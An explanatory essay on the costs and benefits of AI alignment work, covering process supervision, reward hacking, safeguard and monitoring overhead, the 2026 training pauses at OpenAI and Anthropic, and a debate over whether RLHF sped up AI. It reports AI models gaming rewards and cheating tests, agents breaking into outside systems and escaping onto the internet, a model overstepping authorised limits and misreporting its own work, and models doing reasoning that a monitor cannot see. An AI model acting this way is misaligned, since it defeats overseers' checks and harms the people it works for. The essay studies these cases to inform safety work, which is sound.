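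The process-supervised reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so one doubtful step is enough to give an otherwise convincing solution a low score. For example, a solution with three steps rated 0.9 each scores 0.73, while one with steps rated 0.99, 0.99 and 0.4 scores 0.39.

With this reward model, the system solved 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. Lightman and colleagues also tested both reward models on recent exams that GPT-4 couldn't have seen in pretraining, this time having the system choose among 100 solutions. The last column shows the results when the system gives its most common answer instead.

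| Exam | Outcome supervision (%) | Process supervision (%) | Most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All problems | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. They consider it safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, so the reasoning should be easier to understand. A model rewarded only for outcomes might instead learn to exploit weaknesses in how those outcomes are checked.

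The comparison above isn't quite fair, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical and only the feedback differed. To avoid paying for more human labels, they used their large process-supervised model to label the solutions. One group of small reward models learned whether each step was correct, another only whether the whole solution was sound, and a third only whether the final answer was right.

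Judging whole solutions worked better than checking final answers because it no longer rewarded right answers reached by bad reasoning. Step-by-step feedback worked better still because it also identified where the mistake was. If alignment includes reasoning soundly, both gains came from the alignment component itself, since the labels that favour sound reasoning also improve the scores.

But the experiment doesn't show that process supervision made a model more aligned. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, so its reasoning stayed the same. They only got better at choosing among its solutions. The expected alignment benefits would come from using this feedback to train the model that writes the solutions.

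The tax was negative only for performance. A computer can check the final answer to a MATH problem for almost nothing, but process supervision needed people to read solutions line by line. Its development tax was therefore positive, and a company might have gained more by spending the money on something else. An earlier comparison on school mathematics found that process supervision and supervision based only on final answers led to about the same share of correct answers. Lightman and colleagues think this was because the earlier study used much less process supervision than theirs, which suggests that the advantage depends on paying for plenty of labels.

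### Process supervision after 2023

AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* calls OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, released in 2024, the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each reasoning step, known as process supervision, improves both capabilities and alignment. It also mentions a fourfold improvement on a version of the StrongREJECT safety test. But a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it used process supervision. The release of o1 therefore showed that a model could become better at reasoning and safer at once, but not that process supervision was the reason.

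DeepSeek's experience a few months later counts against AE Studio's interpretation. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that it did so because, outside tidy mathematics problems, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that using a model to judge the steps inevitably encourages reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the work properly.

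These results are consistent with Lightman and colleagues' measurements, because a reward model can be good at ranking solutions and still be a poor target for training. Their reward model only had to rank solutions from a model that had never trained against it. During reinforcement learning, a model produces millions of answers and learns to repeat whatever scores well, so it is far more likely to find the reward model's mistakes.

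The results weaken the commercial case for process supervision. R1's reasoning training relied on rules that checked final answers, and the model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for a version of o1. A company that wanted strong reasoning didn't need to reward each step. Process supervision had a negative tax compared with outcome supervision as Lightman and colleagues used it in 2023, but not compared with the best use of outcome supervision two years later.

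Training on outcomes alone also left R1-Zero with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which process supervision might have avoided. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Lightman and colleagues hoped to get readable reasoning as part of a negative tax, but here it came with a small positive tax.

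Rewarding steps can still work in some settings. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* lists Step-KTO among ten examples of alignment research that improves performance. This 2025 method marks each step and the final answer as correct or incorrect. AE Studio reports that it significantly improved accuracy on difficult math problems.

Several of AE Studio's other examples also improve answers by checking them. Shepherd is a small model that criticises other models' answers. Another method trains a model to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones, and it matched competitors that needed 140 times as much computation. In these cases the gain comes from what AE Studio calls alignment, but the technique is finding mistakes, which any developer would want. One of the ten examples, in which a model repeatedly combines and refines its own answers to planning problems, has no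 clear connection with alignment. Another of the ten, Lin and colleagues' weight averaging, reduced a positive tax without making it negative.

### When cheating spoils the training

Like the cheating that METR found, reward hacking is an alignment failure, but it can also make a model less capable. When DeepSeek trained a model with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek says the model learned to exploit biases in the reward model, which can hurt performance on tasks that need complex reasoning.

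The way DeepSeek calculates rewards shows how cheating can waste training. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts. Each attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that, of 16 attempts at a coding problem, one solves it honestly, three cheat by exploiting a flaw in the tests, and twelve fail. If the tests can't detect the cheating, the first four attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of the four passing attempts has an advantage of 1.73, and three-quarters of the encouragement goes to cheating.

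If the developer fixes the tests, only the honest solution gets a reward. The average reward falls to 0.06 and the standard deviation to 0.24, so the honest solution's advantage rises to 3.87 and the cheats' advantage drops to −0.26. Training on the same 16 attempts now reinforces the honest solution more than twice as strongly and discourages cheating.

The gain in this example comes from the alignment component, because the more accurate reward aligns the model. It is also a gain in real ability, even if the model's score on the old tests falls. The size of the gain depends on whether the model ever solves the problem honestly. If all its successes were cheats, training with the fixed tests would have no honest solutions to reward, and the model would stop cheating without getting better at programming.

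DeepSeek's results are better evidence that reward hacking lowers performance than that removing it raises performance. Performance fell as the model exploited its reward, but DeepSeek responded by limiting how long the model trained on that reward, and R1's later coding gains probably came from continued training on reasoning problems. To measure what removing reward hacking adds, a developer would need to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with flawed tests and one with corrected tests, and have people check whether each copy's work does what they asked.

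Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack their rewards became misaligned in other ways. If this is common, a developer that fixes exploitable tests to get better software also gets some protection against wider misbehaviour. Preventing reward hacking is one of the better candidates for a negative alignment tax, because it's hard to see how a competitor could get the same gain in real performance without removing the cheating.

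Developers have a commercial incentive to fix only the cheating that they or their customers notice. A program that fails when a customer runs it is bad for business, but a persuasive report that contains factual errors may still sell well. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in mathematics and coding, where rules can check the answer, but still needed them for tasks like writing, where cheating is also hardest to catch.

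### Understanding what people want

A model is more useful if it can work out what a person is trying to achieve, rather than just following the literal request. Askell and colleagues say a helpful assistant should ask for missing information. If somebody wants to build a website in assembly, a very low-level programming language, it might also suggest something easier.

RLHF at least indirectly rewards a model for understanding what people want, since people tend to prefer answers that meet their needs. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write the assistant's replies in some conversations, and other people preferred the RLHF model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution that this comparison may not be representative of real tasks. It is also unclear from the result whether the model understood people's aims better or just wrote in a style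 they liked.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes several lines of research for building systems that count other people's interests among their own goals. They include empathy, theory of mind (the ability to infer what others think and want) and attention schema theory, which holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. The paper also proposes self-other overlap, which means making a model represent other people more like it represents itself.

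The post gives no capability results for these proposals, and none of the ten examples in AE Studio's later post tests them. The argument that they would improve capability therefore depends on Rosenblatt's suspicion that many social skills require caring about others.

AE Studio's own observations cast some doubt on this. It notes signs that language models already have abilities resembling theory of mind, and nobody had to design the models to care about other people first. If ordinary training on text continues to improve these abilities, self-other overlap might make a model less likely to deceive its users without making it any better at understanding them.

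For a fair test, researchers could train two copies of the same model to predict what people want, and train only one of them to give weight to it. If that copy became better than the other at negotiating, teaching or managing a project, the difference would come from the alignment component. If both improved equally, the gain would come from learning to predict people.

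## The cost of development effort, running safeguards and delay

A model can lose no points on benchmarks and still carry a large alignment tax, because benchmarks measure only what the finished model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies sell models that both score 80. One company spent an extra year aligning its model and runs a second model to check every answer. Its performance tax is zero, but each of its answers takes 20% more computation than the other company's, and the other company had no competition for a year.

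### How much longer alignment takes

The extra year is the subject of Yudkowsky's 2017 claim that alignment takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He was counting serial time, the time taken by steps that have to follow one another, so a company can't shorten it much by hiring more people. If a hasty project takes T years, the careful one takes at least

the smaller of 1.5 × T and T + 2

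The two are equal when T is four years. For longer projects, the two-year limit applies, so the careful version of a 20-year project might take only 10% longer.

The claim is about the ordinary case, so one lucky exception wouldn't refute it, and it covers only paths that developers could reasonably take. Yudkowsky was also writing for people who already accepted that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and therefore wouldn't be aligned just because it was intelligent.

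Besides space probes and NASA's software, he compares aligned AI with rockets, whose cost goes mostly into keeping them from exploding, and with OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers keep the code small and check every part of it for security. He suggests that surgeons would work much faster on large plants if they were allowed to kill 10% of them. He also argues that engineers who don't know which part will fail have to overbuild all of them. For example, strengthening only the Space Shuttle's O-ring seals would have required knowing in advance that the seals were the problem.

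Ordinary post-training resembles these cases only in part. A chatbot's developer can test it in thousands of conversations, release it, look at its mistakes and train it again, which a surgeon can't do with a patient. Nobody has to approve the model's behaviour line by line, because one training run changes how it responds on every subject. The rocket comparison holds only if the careless version would do the same job if it didn't explode. A company that skipped post-training would save time but have a base model that few customers want, so much of the time spent on post-training is part of making the product.

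The analogies fit better when a model can do damage that retraining won't undo. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so the harm came before any release. Yudkowsky's list of likely delays included keeping the AI off the internet, having people approve its most important steps, and stopping to find out what went wrong instead of trying patches until the system seems to run. OpenAI and Anthropic did all of these in some form in 2026. The measures slowed their work, as he expected, but it isn't clear from this whether the delay is close to 50%.

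### Leike's estimates for InstructGPT

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, a system with much lower stakes, cost about 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3.

Leike thought most of this cost didn't depend on the size of the model. If GPT-3 cost 100 units and aligning it cost 10, the same alignment work would add only 1% to the cost of a 1,000-unit model. He didn't expect the share to fall that far in practice, because a company with a more expensive model has reason to put a larger team on aligning it.

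The work also took time because its steps, from collecting prompts to having people evaluate the result, had to be done in order, and most needed several attempts. The process took about nine months for GPT-3. Later, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing much of the data and code.

Nine months would be 50% of an 18-month project, and three months 50% of a six-month one. Leike doesn't say how long GPT-3 took, so we can't tell from his figures whether InstructGPT met Yudkowsky's threshold. OpenAI was already selling GPT-3 while it worked on InstructGPT, so the nine months didn't delay GPT-3's first sales.

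These figures are now dated, and Leike warned against assuming the saving would continue. When models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need AI systems to help them evaluate it, and the tools for that were still under development when he wrote. A company may become very fast at applying its existing methods and then have to wait years for a new one.

### When a tax of 1,000% is affordable

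Time may matter more than computation when AI systems do alignment research for their own developer. In Leike's example, a tax of 1,000% raises the cost of computation for this research from 1% to 11% of the next model's development cost, which the developer could probably afford.

Leike warns that the tax may compound. If the next generation of AI inherits the 1,000% tax and adds another of the same size, the research costs 1% × 11 × 11 = 121% of the model's cost. Even a 10% tax multiplies the cost by 2.6 when it compounds over ten generations. For the work to stay affordable, development budgets have to grow at least as fast as the compounded tax.

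Compounding would matter less if researchers needed to solve alignment only once. Leike considers a case where a fixed amount of research finds a method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. The size of the tax then makes little difference unless it pushes the total cost above what humanity could raise in time. For example, if the research would cost $1 billion before the tax and people could raise $50 billion, a tax of 1,000% would bring the total to $11 billion, and the research could still go ahead. A tax of 10,000% would bring the total to $101 billion, more than people could raise. Leike concludes that a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

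More money can buy more computation, but if each experiment has to wait for the last one, a large budget won't help alignment research catch up with capabilities. Leike therefore recommends starting this research as early as possible and keeping development effort and delay low, even if that requires more computation.

### What safeguards cost to run

Some safeguards run outside the model and add to the cost of every answer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, are separate models that check what users ask Claude and what it answers, and block potentially harmful content. They protect against misuse, so they count as alignment under the broader definition that includes harmlessness. They don't change Claude itself, so its score on a benchmark run without them stays the same.

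Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 version of the classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. Cunningham et al. (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which adds only about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. A company that spends $1 million a month on computation for its answers would pay an extra $237,000 a month for the 2025 version and about $10,000 for the successor.

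The saving comes from checking most conversations cheaply. If a cheap check adds a share a to the computation, a thorough check adds a share b to each conversation it examines, and the cheap check passes on a share q of conversations, then

overhead = a + q × b

Suppose, with invented values, that the cheap check adds 0.2% overhead (a), the thorough check adds 50% (b), and the cheap check sends 2% of cases (q) to the thorough one. The total overhead is then 0.2% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.2%, compared with 50% if the thorough check ran on every case. The cheap check adds very little because it uses signals that Claude already computes while writing an answer. It can also tolerate more false alarms than a classifier that blocks answers, since a false alarm only triggers the thorough check.

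Cunningham et al. report that overhead fell by a factor of 40, but they compare the new system with a higher-overhead design of their own. Compared with the 2025 version, overhead fell by a factor of about 24. The 1% figure is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0, while the refusal rate comes from a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so nobody has reported both for the same model.

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first version's alignment tax limited how far a company could deploy it. That tax was an obstacle in 2025 but had nearly disappeared a year later, which is the kind of reduction Christiano hoped research could bring. The 1% figure doesn't include the research effort, though. In testing alone, people spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the new system, about a year's work for one person.

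Keeping a model's reasoning readable can also take extra computation. A monitor can search a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of deception or cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that this worked much better in almost every test than monitoring only the model's actions and answers. It also found that a small model that reasons for longer can match a large model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

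OpenAI calls the price of choosing the small model a "monitorability tax", and describes it in two ways. Suppose a large model solves 70% of tasks with 1 unit of computation, and a small one needs 2 units to solve 70%. The tax is 100% more computation for the same ability. But the company could also have spent 2 units on letting the large model think for longer. If that would have solved 74% of tasks, the tax is 4 points of performance for the same computation. (These numbers are invented.)

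In its own experiment, OpenAI found that the performance lost in this second comparison was small. It trained a series of models whose pretraining compute ranged over a factor of 100, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. But it trained each model only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding. It also left out waiting time, which could matter to customers if the small model takes longer to finish.

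Monitoring agents during training adds much more overhead than Anthropic's 1%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored, though this varies a lot between tasks. Detectors check all the text the model produces and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use progressively more computation. A company with a fixed number of chips has to take this computation from other work. If it monitored everything, it could do only 83% as much work as before (100/120). OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and tests in which its strongest models have access to tools, so the loss across the whole company is smaller.

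The monitors also take up staff time. When they flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* that the safeguards on its Astra model may also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running agent tasks. A benchmark wouldn't measure this disruption unless somebody ran it with all the safeguards on.

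### The delays of 2026

Outsiders could see the delays of 2026 more easily than the cost of running safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic had already interrupted parts of its training in the spring because models were learning to cheat, and it did so again after finding that Claude models had gained access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both interruptions.

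In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training for the second time. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. The Tribune reported this in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* later in October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

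The table lists the main costs the two companies have disclosed. A training environment is a practice task for a model, together with its tools and its rule for giving rewards.

| Company | What it did in 2026 | Reported size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Undid part of a training run (February) | 3 days of training | Alignment |
| Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments (April) | About a month | Alignment |
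| Anthropic | Moved product engineers to other work (from April) | About 150 people | Security, reliability and privacy |
| Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training environments (summer) | Several weeks | Both |
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release (summer) | 2 weeks | Both |
| OpenAI | Held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Both |
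| OpenAI | Paused its most advanced training again (September) | 11 days | Security |
| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The planned October release | Alignment |

Anthropic lost the three days after it noticed that its Mythos Preview model was gaming its rewards. The model wrote notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and added excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from before it learned to do this, changed the training environments and resumed training.

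By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, partly because a person had to decide on each one that the automatic checks flagged. So it froze all changes for about a month while it rebuilt the system. This is close to Yudkowsky's prediction that the people who have to approve important steps would limit how fast a careful project can go.

A later experiment by Anthropic suggests that the freeze improved alignment somewhat. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. But part of the month's work would have been worth doing even without any concern for alignment. Anthropic flagged over 10% of its environments, some because models could cheat in them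 and others because the task was broken. A developer that cared only about performance would also want to fix the broken ones.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up time and a model that was in some ways better than the one already on sale. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up when a task became hard. But it didn't reliably stay within the limits users had authorised or tell them accurately what it had done. Persistence and overstepping may be connected, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to do something it shouldn't. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying of safety and alignment in general that "there's a trade-off".

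The size of this tax depends on what OpenAI does next. If it retrains the model and releases it in January, it will have lost about three months. If it never releases the model, it will have lost whatever it spent on that version and can't reuse. Some of the delay is ordinary quality control, because an agent that misreports its own work is a worse product, and customers wouldn't have got the full benefit of the unaligned version.

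### Alignment costs and security costs

OpenAI distinguishes alignment, which makes a model less likely to take harmful or unauthorised actions, from security, which limits what the model can reach, and monitoring, which detects trouble. The total of the costs in the table should therefore not be called an alignment tax. One way to separate the costs is to ask which would remain if the model were perfectly aligned.

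A company would still have to protect such a model from theft. Much of the work Anthropic gave the 150 engineers and other staff was of this kind, such as reducing the number of accounts with access to models or customer data. Anthropic began the work in April, before the incidents, and product teams stopped developing most new features while it lasted. Most teams had finished by early summer. If all 150 had spent ten weeks on it, the total would be almost 30 person-years. Little of this is a cost of alignment, although Anthropic also worried that its own models might break out of its systems.

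By contrast, a company wouldn't need to contain a model that it knew would never try to escape. OpenAI hopes to align future models so well that they never trigger its monitors. But it would have to keep paying for the monitors until it could be confident of that, even if the model were already perfectly aligned. Checks before deployment can also delay the use of aligned models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that every model must now undergo before internal use, whether or not it is aligned.

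Counting only the cost of alignment training can make a weak method look cheaper than it is. Suppose a company can spend 2 units on one method and then 20 on monitoring the model, or 10 units on another method and then only 1 on monitoring. Training costs a fifth as much with the first method, but the total is 22 units, compared with 11 for the second.

Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for a real model, because neither has published a full account. OpenAI says only that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It hasn't said how much money it lost, what its chips did during the pauses, or how much earlier Astra would otherwise have come out. The length of a pause is a poor substitute for these figures. A two-week pause loses less than two weeks of work if the chips can do other useful work, and more if the paused work can't restart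 straight away. On 18 August, many of OpenAI's Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first, so the delay probably affected capabilities work more.

### Pausing while competitors continue

A company that pauses also loses ground to any competitor that doesn't. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, used to commit Anthropic to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a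 competitor.

A company can have safety reasons as well as commercial ones for wanting to stay ahead. Suppose a careful company needs a three-month pause to make its next model safe. It can pause and still be ahead if it has a six-month lead, but with no lead it falls three months behind. The most capable model then comes from a company that may have taken less care, in which case the pause has made one model safer but not the world as a whole.

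But if several companies each reason this way, none of them pauses, even if all of them would have preferred to pause together. Each company also has to judge its own lead, which gives it some freedom to decide when the condition applies. And the commitment lapses when competition is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

The pauses later that year show that companies sometimes accept delay even when no commitment forces them to. But the pauses were short, and most followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies. Both leading competitors were also slowing parts of their work at about the same time, so each had less to lose to the other. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) welcomed OpenAI's pause only cautiously, and expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts last. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued there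 that what matters is whether laboratories take "enough time" to meet reasonable standards, by choice or because they have to.

Anthropic now says the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. If companies coordinated a delay, customers would still wait longer for better models, but no company would fall behind the others by waiting, provided that each could check that the others had stopped too.

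## How alignment research advances capabilities

Alignment research can speed up AI development, although safeguards and pauses slow it. Developers may adopt an alignment method because it makes their models better. The method may also make products more useful, which attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for stronger models. Research on how models work might suggest better designs. Developers can also use a tool for judging difficult work to train models to do that work. An AI system that can do alignment research may also be able to do capabilities research.

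*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both aims, calls RLHF the most prominent case of alignment work that also improves capabilities. Developers adopted it, but people disagree about how much it sped up AI and whether somebody else would soon have developed it anyway.

### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, when Leike took over his team. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people often can't judge consequences, and because an AI might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

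Christiano hoped to fix these problems with more elaborate methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training an AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to use RLHF to show that it could work, so that people would take an interest in the harder problems. Debate also needs much of the same machinery as RLHF. And he thought researchers would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it.

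The work went more slowly than he had planned. A language-model prototype in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up, and OpenAI didn't finish its first RLHF project on language models until 2019. A follow-up seemed good enough for real products, and some of the team began the work that led to InstructGPT. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF.

### Christiano's defence

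In January 2023, Christiano responded to people who thought this work had done more harm than good. He argued that safety researchers usually contribute little to capabilities, because there are few of them, they aren't trying to speed up progress, and each extra person adds less to a crowded field. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 2% of AI researchers work on safety and each adds a quarter as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does, together they account for about 0.5% of progress. But some projects may contribute much more than the average, and Christiano accepted that the details of a particular project could overturn his general argument.

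He also argued that training models only to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF for the products of the time, and that the more commercially valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it.

His other argument was that holding RLHF back would create an overhang. If chatbots stay clumsy, people underestimate what AI can do and spend less on it. Once somebody fixes the clumsiness, spending and capabilities rise more abruptly than they would have otherwise. Christiano would rather have the training run that produces transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company that has spent only $1 billion can still scale up very quickly. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to dangerous ones, so he valued extra time in 2023 less than extra time later. He thought these effects would cancel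 most of the benefit of a delay.

One commenter asked whether it would be better to take the delay and then collectively decide not to rush. The overhang argument would fail if that happened, but Christiano had little reason to expect such a decision from competing companies. In any case, the argument is about how much a delay is worth, so it gives no reason to think that RLHF caused only a small speed-up.

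Christiano later guessed how much his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI. He thought he was probably among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate it, though not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures include his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF, and he called them wild guesses.

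### How much ChatGPT was worth

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

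Christiano called this unreasonable. He thought that if Habryka gave this much credit to every important product, company and decision, the total would far exceed the actual variation in AI investment. Habryka replied with a rough calculation for 2023:

- Total AI investment, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft, was $200–500 billion.
- Investment can vary by about 50% from year to year, which is $100–250 billion.
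- About half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depends on how well AI products do.

ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8–20% of the variation due to products, which he thought reasonable for by far the most successful AI product to date.

Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. Out of $200–500 billion, $10 billion is only 2–5%, and he was probably happy to accept that. He also pointed out a flaw in the objection about totals. When many independent events each push investment up or down, their variances add up, but the sizes of their effects don't. With 100 events that each move investment by $10 billion, the standard deviation of the total is

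√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

so many events can each have a $10 billion effect without exceeding the actual variation.

The $200–500 billion figure was a guess. Another commenter thought about $50 billion was more realistic for the major companies. If ChatGPT did cause $10 billion of investment, that would be 20% of the smaller total. But if it caused 8–20% of the variation due to products, as in Habryka's calculation, its effect would be $1–2.5 billion, which is again 2–5% of the total.

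Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Since 2–5% of a year is 7–18 days, his one-year estimate assumes that progress rises by a smaller percentage than spending, which is likely if a company can't hire good researchers as fast as it raises money. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

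Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, and so would speed it up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. This alone would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to 3–10 weeks. He also expected the investment to attract more investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

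He was at least as worried that Google and Microsoft had joined the race, because he considered them less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and thought their rivalry would make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and that sudden breakthroughs could also make the public more supportive of regulation.

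All these figures are for ChatGPT's impact. Habryka attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF, which would be at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano thought OpenAI would have had much the same success without RLHF. By the end, they therefore disagreed more about RLHF's impact than about ChatGPT's.

### What RLHF added to ChatGPT

Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its free, simple chat interface and to the public not knowing how much language models had already improved. As evidence that RLHF mattered less, he compared two models that OpenAI had sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. In the side-by-side comparisons Christiano had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

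This comparison is weak evidence about RLHF as a whole. The answers that text-davinci-002 imitated included model outputs from OpenAI that people had rated highly, so human feedback had improved both models. OpenAI also warned that its models might differ in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate even the effect of the reinforcement learning.

The rate of bad answers may also be a better comparison than average quality. Habryka thought that the main problem with earlier chatbots had been controlling what they said, and that RLHF was much better than imitation at preventing bad answers. Suppose one chatbot behaves acceptably in 99% of conversations and another in 99.9%. Most users wouldn't notice the difference, but in a million conversations a day, the first would behave badly in 10,000 and the second in 1,000. A company that worries about its reputation might release only the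 second.

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some of its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded from this example that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one.

Other commenters suggested that Microsoft might have trained the chatbot badly. It often repeated itself, which even text-davinci-002 didn't do. Another suggested explanation was that Bing's chatbot could search the web, and users were deliberately publishing text for it to find. Habryka admitted that poor training data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that Microsoft couldn't fix the chatbot with more imitation training alone.

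The example depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot, so it doesn't settle the argument. But Habryka was probably right that comparing average answers understates the commercial value of RLHF, because a chatbot's worst answers matter a lot when a company decides whether it is safe to release.

### Whether others would have built it anyway

Habryka pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, so competitors had even longer than he said to copy a method that OpenAI had already published.

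Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had probably built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would have moved to language models after GPT-3 and done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka wasn't convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted that, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

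Even if Christiano is right about Schulman, the argument threatens the benefits of his work as well as its harms. If others would have built RLHF a few months later, Christiano's team caused only a few months of extra commercial pressure, but also gave safety researchers only a few months' head start. In a simple model,

net effect = months gained × (benefit per month − harm per month)

Reducing the number of months makes the net effect smaller but can't turn a harm into a benefit. One commenter concluded that the work was neither good nor bad overall if others would have done it. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and differently matters a lot. He compared the conclusion to saying that scaling up language models has no effect on AGI because people would have done it anyway.

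A better version of his defence is that the benefits and the harms began at different times. His team developed RLHF before it mattered commercially, and he thought others would have developed it when it did. Suppose his work gave safety researchers RLHF four years early but gave companies a product only two months early. The months gained are then 48 for the benefit and 2 for the harm, and the work could be good overall even if each month of commercial acceleration does far more damage than a month of safety research does good. (These numbers are invented too.)

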